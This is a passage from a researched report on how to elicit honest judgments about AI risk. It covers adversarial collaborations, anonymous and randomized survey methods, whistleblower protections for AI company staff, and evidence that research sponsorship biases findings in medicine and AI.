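Researchers in other fields have used adversarial collaboration to settle disputes about loss aversion, parapsychology and theories of consciousness. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 such projects, and 29 people from 13 projects answered. About 34 percent of respondents reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. One respondent complained that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

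No respondent said that the results favored their opponent. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved toward them, and five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. This may be partly because most results were mixed. The arbiters usually found that both sides had been somewhat right and had exaggerated. But people who felt they had lost may have been less willing to answer, and some who did answer may have interpreted the results in their own favor despite having agreed on the test.

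Most participants rated the work better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though 9 of them only under particular conditions. Everyone who responded had finished or nearly finished a project, although the researchers knew of one that had collapsed, after which the opponents published separately. Participants were also rating their own work, so their ratings are weak evidence that it was more accurate.

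Their accounts of how the work went are more persuasive. One participant found that their own team's analytical choice had partly caused a dramatic contradiction with an earlier model. Arbiters could see which methods each team would have chosen alone, and how those choices would have produced confident, contradictory results. One arbiter hid the experimental conditions from herself while analyzing the data so that she couldn't favor either side.

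If a theory's leading advocates refuse to take part, Isch et al. suggest recruiting their less prominent colleagues. In the AI debate, this might mean inviting a company's researchers instead of its chief executive. The researchers have less of a public record to defend, though they may still own shares.

### A test that every camp accepted

Political psychologists have argued for decades about who is most reluctant to change their minds. Some say conservatives are, others say the left and right are equally rigid, and others say extremists on both sides are the most rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published work supporting each view.

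The collaborators began with 44 ways of measuring rigidity and discarded any that one of them considered flawed. The only one left was how far people change their minds when they see evidence against a claim they believed or for a claim they doubted. The collaborators then tested the materials on about 2,000 people to find political claims that were fair to both sides. One pair of claims was that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. A moderator from outside the three camps, who had no part in the design, ran the analysis.

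In the two main studies, which had 6,181 participants, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51 percent of the time. People with extreme views were also slightly more rigid on some measures. Opponents who held three different theories jointly concluded that broad claims about a strong link between ideology and belief updating are probably unjustified.

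This shows how the method can improve evidence, since any one of the camps could have picked a favorable measure from the other 43 and published a more dramatic result. But the right to reject a measure can also introduce bias. A researcher may sincerely find fault with a test she expects to lose, so the tests that remain may be those on which nobody expects a clear defeat. Bowes and colleagues also decided not to set in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, and the effects are so small that defenders of all three theories can find some support in the results.

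### Joint statements, reversed debates and AI assistants

A full collaboration takes months, and some opponents have tried quicker formats. In 2025 the team behind *AI 2027* issued a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. A joint statement can keep outsiders from assuming that two camps disagree about everything. But the signatories choose what to include, do not have to run a test, and can understand the same sentence differently. If both sides agree that "advanced AI needs careful oversight," one may mean a government license and the other a company's own review.

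*Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy* describes another format, which Boeree calls experimental. Kokotajlo and Ball, a writer on AI policy, first held an ordinary debate about whether governments should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view and attack his own, and finally they looked for a position that combined the two. Someone who argues against himself in public will find it harder to pretend later that the other side has no case. But a skilled speaker can make a good case for a view without taking it any more seriously.

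Researchers have also begun to use AI in adversarial collaborations. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes its use in a dispute among psychologists. AI could reduce the work these collaborations require, for instance by drafting possible tests for both camps to accept or reject. In a dispute about AI, however, the company that made the model might have an interest in the answer. The two camps could use models from competing companies, but those companies may share that interest.

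### Scoring the two camps in 2030

The outcomes of events forecast by the 2023 participants will show which camp better foresaw the rest of the decade. The concerned group's median forecast was an 80% chance that by 2030 the US would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the skeptics' was 10%. Such a requirement would favor the concerned group's forecast by a factor of 8 (80/10), and its absence would favor the skeptics' by 4.5 (90/20). A positive finding on self-replication would favor the concerned group by a factor of 25, and its absence would favor the skeptics by about 1.3.

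The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much these results should affect anyone's view of the risk by 2100. One camp could win decisively on the question about required tests, for example, without learning anything that either side considers relevant to catastrophe.

The scores will also provide little evidence about whether the collaboration made anyone more accurate, because everyone took part in it. To test this, researchers could recruit a larger group of skeptics and concerned experts and randomly assign each person to work with an opponent or study alone for the same number of hours. Both groups would then forecast the same events over the next year or two. If the people who had worked with opponents earned better scores, that would be evidence that collaboration had made them more accurate, even if they disagreed as much as before.

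## Anonymous and protected elicitation

An employee of an AI company who thinks its next model is dangerous may not want to say so in a public forecast or a joint study, because her manager could find out. Anonymous surveys are meant to protect her by hiding who gave which answer. Legal protection forbids her employer from retaliating even if it knows what she said.

### What anonymity can repair

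*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why people answer sensitive questions falsely. They may fear material consequences, such as losing a job. They may fear what others will think of them. Or they may not want to admit something unpleasant to themselves, a motive that remains even when answers are perfectly anonymous.

Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety researchers think a planned release is reckless, but half of those 40 would keep quiet in a meeting. An anonymous survey could raise the visible share from 20 percent to 40. If another 15 would be worried too, had their shares in the company not led them to a more comfortable view, the survey will still count them as unworried. Anonymity can bring stated beliefs closer to held beliefs, but it leaves sincere bias where it was. (At an organization that campaigns against AI, the opinion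 people hide may be that the danger is small.)

In the simplest version, the organizers leave out the names. This protects people fairly well in a survey of thousands, but not in a team of eight. If all eight say a release is reckless, their manager knows what each of them thinks, and if only one does, she can probably guess who. Background questions make guessing easier. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postal code, gender and date of birth can identify 87 percent of Americans. Respondents who know this may hold back even if the organizers would never try to identify them.

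Anonymity can also make people careless. People admit to more embarrassing things when nobody can trace their answers, but Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) argue in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* that more admissions aren't necessarily more accurate, though researchers often take them as a sign of honesty. According to The Psychologist, they warned that for students who fill in questionnaires as a course requirement, a promise of anonymity "may serve to sanction half-hearted survey completion." They were cautious about how far the finding generalizes. AI researchers who volunteer for a survey about their own field probably care more about their answers than those students do.

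### Hiding the answer in random noise

Randomized response protects people even from someone who sees their individual answers. Suppose an outside researcher asks a company's staff whether they have kept quiet about a safety problem. Each person privately flips a fair coin, says yes regardless of the truth if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. A yes therefore doesn't prove that someone kept quiet, because the coin may have required that answer.

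Let *c* be the chance that the coin forces a yes, and *π* the share of people for whom yes is the true answer. Then

share who say yes = *c* + (1 − *c*)*π*

and so

*π* = (share who say yes − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

With a fair coin, a 60 percent rate of yes answers implies that (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5, or 20 percent, of people kept quiet about a problem. A manager who sees one person's yes should raise her estimate of the chance that this person kept quiet from 20 percent to only 33 percent.

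The noise makes the estimate less precise. With 100 respondents, its standard error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly, so researchers need six times as many people for the same precision. With 20 respondents, the standard error is 22 points, more than the share researchers are trying to measure. Randomized response is therefore least useful in small teams, even though a plain survey offers the least protection there.

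The coin-flip method also requires innocent people whose coin lands heads to say yes, which sounds incriminating. Only people with nothing to confess can say no without breaking the rules, so no is the safe answer. If a quarter of the innocent people who get heads say no anyway, the share of yes answers falls from 60 percent to 50, and the estimated share of people with something to confess falls from 20 percent to zero.

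The crosswise model avoids this by giving people no obviously safe answer. Respondents consider the sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, and report only whether their two answers are the same or different. Researchers know roughly what share of mothers were born in those months, so they can estimate the share of respondents whose true answer to the sensitive question is yes.

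In a list experiment, people report only how many statements on a list apply to them. One random group sees four harmless statements, and another sees the same four plus the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, about 30 percent of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement. This is easier to follow than a coin rule, but it doesn't protect people who give the highest or lowest possible answer. Someone who answers "five" has admitted that every statement applies to her, including the sensitive one. Someone who answers "zero" has revealed that none do, which is a problem if denying the sensitive statement could get her into trouble.

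### Tests against known answers

*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2015) checked these techniques against a real vote. In 2011 Mississippi held a referendum on declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found that 44 percent of likely voters planned to vote no, but 57.6 percent of voters did. The researchers then surveyed 2,655 people in 19 counties who had voted. Direct questions underestimated the no vote by more than 20 points in most of these counties. The list experiment was closer to the actual result, and randomized response was closer still.

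This is good evidence that people lied and that the techniques helped. But Rosenfeld and colleagues chose counties with an unexpectedly high "no" vote, where they thought people had most to hide, so the techniques could help more than usual. They could also compare only county totals, because nobody knows how each person voted.

County totals can hide errors that cancel out. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) looked for such errors by giving over 6,000 people a chance to cheat at dice and then asking whether they had. In one game, players privately predicted a roll and got $2 if they said they had been right. Only one prediction in six should have succeeded, so the surplus of claims showed that about 25 percent of all players had cheated. Direct questions and two kinds of randomized response each produced an estimate below 5 percent. The crosswise model came closest,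 at about 15 percent.

But the crosswise model came close partly because it counted some honest players as cheaters. Only about 28 percent of the cheaters admitted cheating, while about 11 percent of the honest players gave answers that counted as confessions, presumably because the instructions confused them. Honest players were three times as numerous, so they contributed 8 of the estimate's 15 percentage points. In a second game, where the organizers could see each roll, only 5 percent cheated. Asking people directly gave the right figure, but *More is not always better* reports that the crosswise model overestimated it by about 8 points.

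Other tests have found the same flaw. Höglinger and Diekmann asked people whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Almost nobody in the sample should have said yes to either, but *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* reports that their crosswise estimates were 8 and 5 percent. Wolter and Diekmann warn in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* that list experiments can also count "innocent" people as "guilty."

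It is hard to say why randomized response worked in Mississippi and failed with dice. Rosenfeld and colleagues used telephone interviews and stress the value of a practice round, whereas the dice players were alone at a screen. Höglinger and Jann cite an older review, mostly of interviews and paper questionnaires, which also found that the technique improved answers on average, though results varied widely. Newer online studies have mostly been disappointing. For AI, false confessions are the greater worry. If only 2 percent of a laboratory's staff had seen something alarming, a technique that wrongly counted a tenth of the others as witnesses would raise the estimate to about 12 percent and cause a scandal based mostly on confusion.

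### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Random noise makes honesty safer without giving anyone a positive reason to be honest. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, introduced, supplies a reward, and does so for questions whose true answer nobody can check. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

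log (share who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted and loses points if it is less common. (A full version also scores the predictions for accuracy.)

The idea depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose a worried employee thinks 40 percent of her colleagues are worried, while a calm employee thinks only 20 percent are. Each knows that the other sort of person would predict differently. The worried employee therefore expects the average prediction to fall between 20 and 40 percent, which she considers too low. She expects "worried" to be surprisingly common. The calm employee makes the same argument for "calm." With natural logarithms, they expect these scores:

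| Employee | Expected score for "worried" | Expected score for "calm" |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| Calm | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Each of them does best by telling the truth, even the worried employee, who believes she is in the minority. Reciprocal scoring would instead reward her for moving her answer toward what she expects the others to say. *Surprising Popularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that the organizers never have to learn the true answer, whereas with a prediction market they do. This makes the method attractive for questions about catastrophe in 2100. Like a proper scoring rule, though, it does not correct a sincere bias.

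The proof also needs assumptions that real surveys won't meet exactly, such as a large sample and people who all started from the same belief. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, therefore tested the truth serum on a list of names and terms, a third of them invented. A control group claimed to recognize 20 percent of the invented items, compared with 14 percent among people who could win $25 for a high truth-serum score. Paying other participants 10 cents for every item they claimed to know raised false recognition to 42 percent, but it was 14 percent when the researchers combined this bribe with the truth serum. In a second experiment with a larger bribe, false recognition was 55 percent with the bribe alone and 16 percent with the truth serum added.

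This result is the most relevant to experts with a stake in the answer, because the scoring overcame an incentive to lie. But that incentive was a few dollars, and the prize for honesty was worth more. A laboratory employee who fears for her career would need a much larger prize, and whoever paid it would have to know who she is.

The method's inventor and two colleagues avoided the problem of payment in a survey of American academic psychologists about questionable research practices. They told one randomly chosen group that donations to a charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the truth serum. Of the 5,964 psychologists they contacted, 2,155 responded.

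| Practice | Admitted in ordinary anonymous survey | Admitted with truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of the outcomes measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping early because the result looked good | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The truth serum raised admissions only a little for practices that psychologists considered defensible and more for those they were ashamed of, which is what we would expect if it reduced lying. Only the middle two increases were clearly larger than chance would produce. The psychologists did not learn how the scoring worked, so some may have responded to the announcement that an algorithm could reward truthfulness, whatever the algorithm did.

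In a later preregistered experiment with 877 people, the truth serum seemed to backfire. People in the truth-serum groups agreed less with socially undesirable opinions, such as prejudice against the old, than people who received ordinary pay. The researchers took this as a failure, but that conclusion depends on the assumption that a more embarrassing answer is more honest, which was wrong in the dice games. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017) avoids this assumption by testing the method where the overall distribution of honest answers is known, and reports that honesty improved. The truth serum can therefore work, but nobody has shown that it works on people whose careers are at stake.

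### The Delphi method

All these techniques collect answers without letting people learn from each other. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed early in the Cold War, lets experts respond to each other anonymously. Each expert independently gives an estimate and reasons for it. A coordinator sends everyone a summary without names, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats for a few rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one, and for the famous one to change position without the other experts knowing. But the coordinator usually knows who wrote what, so the method protects experts from each other more than from whoever runs it.

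In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers ranged from about 170 to 360. Nobody could check the answer, so the exercise shows only that their estimates converged.

Gene Rowe and George Wright later reviewed experiments with checkable answers. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of individual estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong added prediction markets to the comparison. Their 227 participants estimated percentages for ten factual questions. Overall, the methods did not differ significantly. Delphi was more accurate than face-to-face meetings on two questions and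 less accurate on none, while the markets were less accurate than meetings on three and more accurate on none.

Delphi is probably somewhat more accurate than a meeting, and it is cheap to run. But few participants in Delphi experiments want a particular answer to be true or have a boss in the room. Anonymity might help more among people who do, or less if a coordinator with a stake in the answer decides which arguments go into the summary.

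### Surveys of researchers and of company staff

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask for opinions directly and publish the results without names. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts contacted people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, answered. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put at least a 10 percent chance on advanced AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad.

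Anonymity can't help with the 85 percent who didn't reply. If none of them shared the view held by 38 percent of respondents, the true share would be about 6 percent, and if all of them did, it would be about 91 percent. Both extremes are very unlikely, but worried researchers may be more willing to answer, or busy researchers at the leading companies may be less willing, and more privacy would not help us determine which.

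No published study of AI experts appears to have randomly assigned some to answer anonymously and others by name. Such a study would be easy to run, since organizers could tell half of the experts that their names will be published and the other half that they won't. Without one, nobody knows how far experts' public statements about risk differ from their private beliefs, or in which direction.

Companies also survey their own staff, and their answers can affect whether a model counts as dangerous. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. To decide whether it had crossed a threshold, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

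The 16 respondents had used the model for real work, which few outsiders had, so their opinion is valuable. But the company wrote the question, picked the respondents, read the answers and made the decision. Even if the 16 were a random sample, zero out of 16 would be compatible with about 17 percent of similar staff thinking the opposite. In a group that small, leaving out names offers little protection. If managers then question only the people who gave inconvenient answers, it offers none, and a second round of answers will probably look more agreeable. Staff would be better protected if an outside evaluator chose the respondents, collected the answers and published the totals.

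### Letters, contracts and the law

Employees can write an open letter to raise a question that nobody has asked them. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called for protection for staff who criticize their employers over risk. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This suggests that those four expected retaliation for signing, though people who sign a letter about retaliation are likely to be those who fear it most.

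Contracts were a major reason former employees kept quiet. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, refused when he left in 2024, and thought he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After press reports that May, OpenAI released former employees from these terms. Until then, former employees' silence was poor evidence that they were satisfied with the company.

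Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, but much of what worries AI employees is legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by forbidding developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report, internally or to the authorities, a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and pass the reports on to senior officers and directors. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports of suspected violations.

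| Source of information | Who decides what it is about | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | The survey's organizers | The organizers, while the public sees totals |
| Company staff survey | The company | The company, which may publish a summary |
| Open letter | The employees who draft it | Everyone, but without some of the names |
| Internal channel under SB 53 | The employee, within the law's terms | The company, including senior officers and directors |
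| EU reporting channel | The person reporting, within the EU's AI rules | The AI Office |

The Californian protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. A safety researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10 percent may not either, since that estimate does not identify a specific danger. These channels also collect only bad news, so an employee who thinks her colleagues exaggerate the risk has nothing to report. A regulator can use the reports to learn about particular failures but should not treat their number as a measure of what staff believe.

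### What an anonymous claim is worth

Readers of an anonymous warning can't check its author's track record or what she stands to gain, and they can't ask her what she meant. "A current employee" might have run the safety tests or only heard about them from a colleague. Receiving many warnings doesn't help much either. If a company has 1,000 employees and 1 percent of them would warn about any powerful model, we should expect ten anonymous warnings even when the model is safe.

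A trusted intermediary, such as a journalist or a regulator, can confirm an anonymous author's job and pass questions to her without revealing her name. This makes a factual claim, such as that a company skipped a test, much easier to check. It helps less with a claim that the risk is 30 percent, because readers would want to see her forecasting record. She could build one by forecasting for years under one pseudonym, and a tournament could score her like anyone else. But the more she writes about what she knows best, the easier it is for her colleagues to identify her.

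## The sponsorship funding effect

Hiding a researcher's name can protect her from her employer, but the employer still decides which studies to pay for and often which results to release. Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how such control affects evidence. They have found that sponsored studies reach conclusions that favor the sponsor more often than other studies do, a pattern called the funding effect. This is a difference between groups of studies, so it doesn't prove that any particular sponsored study is wrong or that anyone cheated.

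### How large the effect is in medicine

The best measurement of this effect comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

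These figures are risk ratios, meaning one percentage divided by another. If 50 of 100 independent studies favor a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies will. Even if sponsorship caused the whole difference, 50 of those 64 would have been favorable anyway, and a reader can't tell which ones.

*Pharmaceutical Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome and Quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003), an earlier review of drug research, reported an odds ratio of 4.05. This looks far larger than the later review's figure partly because it compares the odds of a favorable finding rather than its probability. If 50 of 100 studies with other sponsors were favorable, an odds ratio of 4.05 would imply about 80 of 100 for industry-sponsored studies, or a risk ratio of 1.6. The earlier review also included studies of whether drugs were worth their cost, which the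 later one did not.

Standard quality checks did not account for the difference, because sponsored studies did at least as well on them as other studies. Cochrane found that sponsored studies assigned patients randomly and kept track of them about as well as others, and were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got the treatment).

The effect does not appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical trials, lists 11 earlier studies of surgery, of which five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not. The effect was clearer in research on milk, soft drinks and juice. Katan (2007) reports in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* that none of 16 intervention studies funded only by industry had an unfavorable result, compared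 with 7 of 19 others.

### Five ways to influence research without fraud

A sponsor can influence research by choosing the question. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that the nonsmoking wives of heavy smokers in Japan had up to twice the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers' wives. *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, by Hong and Bero, documents the industry's attempts to produce a credible alternative study. Rechecking a surprising result is good science, but a company that pays to recheck only unwelcome results will leave errors in its favor uncorrected.

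A sponsor can also choose a favorable comparison. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) describes a dispute over St. John's wort, an herbal remedy that an unsponsored review had found effective for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial and concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. A critic objected that the trial's patients were seriously depressed and that even the herb's advocates didn't claim it would help such patients. Pfizer's researchers objected, among other things, that the earlier studies had used inadequate doses of the comparison antidepressants. The review and the trial could both have been right about the patients they studied.

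The choice of outcome measure matters too. Merck's stated purpose in one trial of its painkiller Vioxx was to show that it caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen. Doctors would have learned little about heart risks from an accurate report of stomach problems. According to an article in ProMarket, Merck also hid evidence that Vioxx increased the risk of heart attack or stroke, which, if true, is worse than choosing a convenient measure.

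Sponsors can influence what gets published without hiding a known danger. Oostrom found 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, but her data contained results for only 23 percent of them. Suppose a drug is no better than a placebo, so it has an even chance of looking slightly better in any one trial. If its manufacturer runs four trials, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one will look favorable. If the manufacturer publishes only that one, readers will get the wrong idea of the drug even if the trial was flawless.

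Finally, authors can word a result favorably. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003) examined 370 trials. Authors recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice in 51 percent of company-funded trials, compared with 16 percent of nonprofit-funded trials. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how well the drugs worked and how many side effects they had, so company-funded authors seem to have drawn stronger conclusions from similar data.

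*Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* documents one case in which the tobacco industry paid for a review of sudden infant deaths and the review's conclusions about secondhand smoke changed in the industry's favor. Secondhand smoke multiplies the odds of such a death by an estimated 1.4 to 5.1, a range that overlaps with the one for putting babies to sleep on their stomachs.

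### Reviews of passive smoking

Writing a review allows more freedom than running a trial, because the writer decides which studies to trust and what to conclude from them. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 written by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 percent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 percent).

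BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with ties to the industry were 88 times more likely to reach that conclusion, but this figure is another odds ratio. They were about seven times as likely to reach it (94% versus 13%). A difference remained after Barnes and Bero adjusted for the reviews' quality, topic and peer-review status.

Passive smoking causes disease, so the conclusions that suited the sponsor in this case were also less accurate. The money may not have changed anyone's mind, since the industry could have looked for authors who already doubted the danger. Either way, someone who read only the industry's reviewers would have been misled.

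The evidence from reviews of drug trials is weaker. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40 percent of industry-supported reviews recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22 percent of the others. That gap could have been due to chance, though the researchers had found a clearer difference in an earlier comparison that matched reviews by drug and disease.

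### Do sponsors simply pick winners?

A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, so companies have good reason to test drugs they expect to work. Suppose 64 percent of the drugs companies test are effective, compared with 50 percent of those universities test. Even if every study were accurate, the risk ratio for favorable results would then be about 1.27.

Oostrom tested this explanation by comparing trials of the same drugs against the same alternatives. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, so she extended the comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

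On average, a drug looked 49 percent more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was involved. In sponsored trials of paroxetine, for example, 47 percent of patients responded to the drug and 31 percent responded to the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the manufacturer's involvement, 25 percent responded to the drug and 23 percent to the placebo, a gap of 2 points.

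Companies' choosing drugs that were likely to succeed can't explain this difference, because the drugs were the same. But companies also tested more effective drugs and compared them with weaker competitors, so part of the effect Cochrane measured may come from honest selection.

Dosage, length of treatment and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness explained very little of the difference. Unpublished trials seem to explain more. Oostrom found 77 of them. When she assumed that each was one of four similar trials, the sponsorship effect fell by about half. When she assumed that every trial in her data was one of four, with the other three unpublished, it fell by about 90 percent. These estimates are rough because nobody knows how the missing trials turned out.

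The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require preregistration. This is better evidence for registration than the heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied, because Oostrom compared the same drugs with and without sponsorship. But other rules and habits were changing at the same time, including pressure on companies to report their results.

### How much of AI research companies pay for

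*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. These figures are minimums, since papers don't always acknowledge their funders. From 2018 to 2022, 12 percent of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none.

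Company money also reaches researchers whose papers acknowledge no company. Gnewuch and Ruas cite one study in which a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. In another study they cite, 59 percent of the papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that the large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for such companies or received their money.

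Gnewuch and Ruas judge that these companies have an oligopoly or monopoly over computing power, data and skilled staff, but they don't base this on a measured share. An independent laboratory can buy a drug to test, but it can't buy the records of how millions of people use a chatbot. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the companies facing possible regulation own the data that regulators would need. These companies can therefore influence outside research by granting or refusing access to their data, even if they don't fund the research.

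### Do AI findings depend on who paid?

Most of the direct evidence concerns medical AI. In *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, Husarek, Hess and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of software that detects fractures in X-rays. The software caught 94 percent of fractures in industry-funded studies and 89 percent in the others. But it correctly cleared 86 percent of X-rays without a fracture in the industry-funded studies and 90 percent in the others.

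Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a fracture. At the rates in the industry-funded studies, the software would find 188 fractures and raise 112 false alarms. At the rates in the other studies, it would find 178 and raise 80. A company could make its product look better by advertising only the number of fractures found, but finding 10 more fractures while raising 32 more false alarms isn't clearly an improvement. The industry-funded studies were also few and did not always cover the same products, and Husarek and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain the difference.

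Researchers could make similar comparisons in other fields. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of commercial AI that analyzes images of the eye, of which 50 (38 percent) were independent of the manufacturer. In software engineering, *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) separates research that toolmakers paid for from independent research. It warns that positive results may be more likely to be published, especially when they come from the toolmakers. But some of these studies measure the time programmers take and others count lines of code, so results could differ between funders because the studies used different measures.

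For general-purpose models, developers usually choose the comparisons themselves. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on language models that anyone can download. Developers reran the competing models under the same conditions in only eight reports, and copied at least some of the competitors' scores from other reports in 22. Eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Developers therefore have plenty of opportunity to make flattering comparisons, but these counts do not measure how often they do. A developer can also pay for the test itself, as OpenAI did with the FrontierMath mathematics problems.

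Oostrom measured how much the results of antidepressant trials depend on who paid for them. No published study appears to have done the same for the safety results of leading AI models, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

### Which questions get asked

Funding can influence which questions a field studies, even if every answer is correct. Suppose a sponsor pays for 90 studies of how AI might fail and 10 of how people might catch the failures. If half of each group find something, the literature will contain 45 reasons to worry and 5 reasons for reassurance. A policymaker who counts papers will get a distorted impression, even though all the work is honest.

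Evidence on how funding affects AI research is better for topics than for conclusions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Company researchers increasingly worked on testing models and on alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend), both of which mostly take place before release. Only university researchers still paid attention to ethics and bias.

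Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the companies' neglect of these subjects, but since universities neglect them almost as much, something other than profit must also lead researchers away, perhaps the difficulty of getting data. Someone who thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone would probably welcome the companies' focus on alignment.

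Research on social media shows a similar pattern. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals and found that 49 percent had authors with recent ties to a technology company. These ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on the platforms' own dynamics. That would suit a company that prefers to blame its users. But researchers who want to experiment on users may need the company's help, so the topic could lead to the tie instead of the reverse.

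Work with industry ties also got about twice as much attention as other work in citations, news coverage and policy documents. Readers may therefore see sponsors' preferred questions more often than they would if all papers got equal attention.

### Funders who expect catastrophe, and funders who don't

All these studies sorted research by its ties to companies, so they can't show whether philanthropic money has a similar effect. Some of the foundations that pay for AI safety research expect the danger to be high. Unlike a drug company whose product works, they earn nothing if they are right. But their staff have reputations and years of past grants to defend, and a researcher who needs another grant may hesitate to report that the problem is smaller than the foundation thinks.

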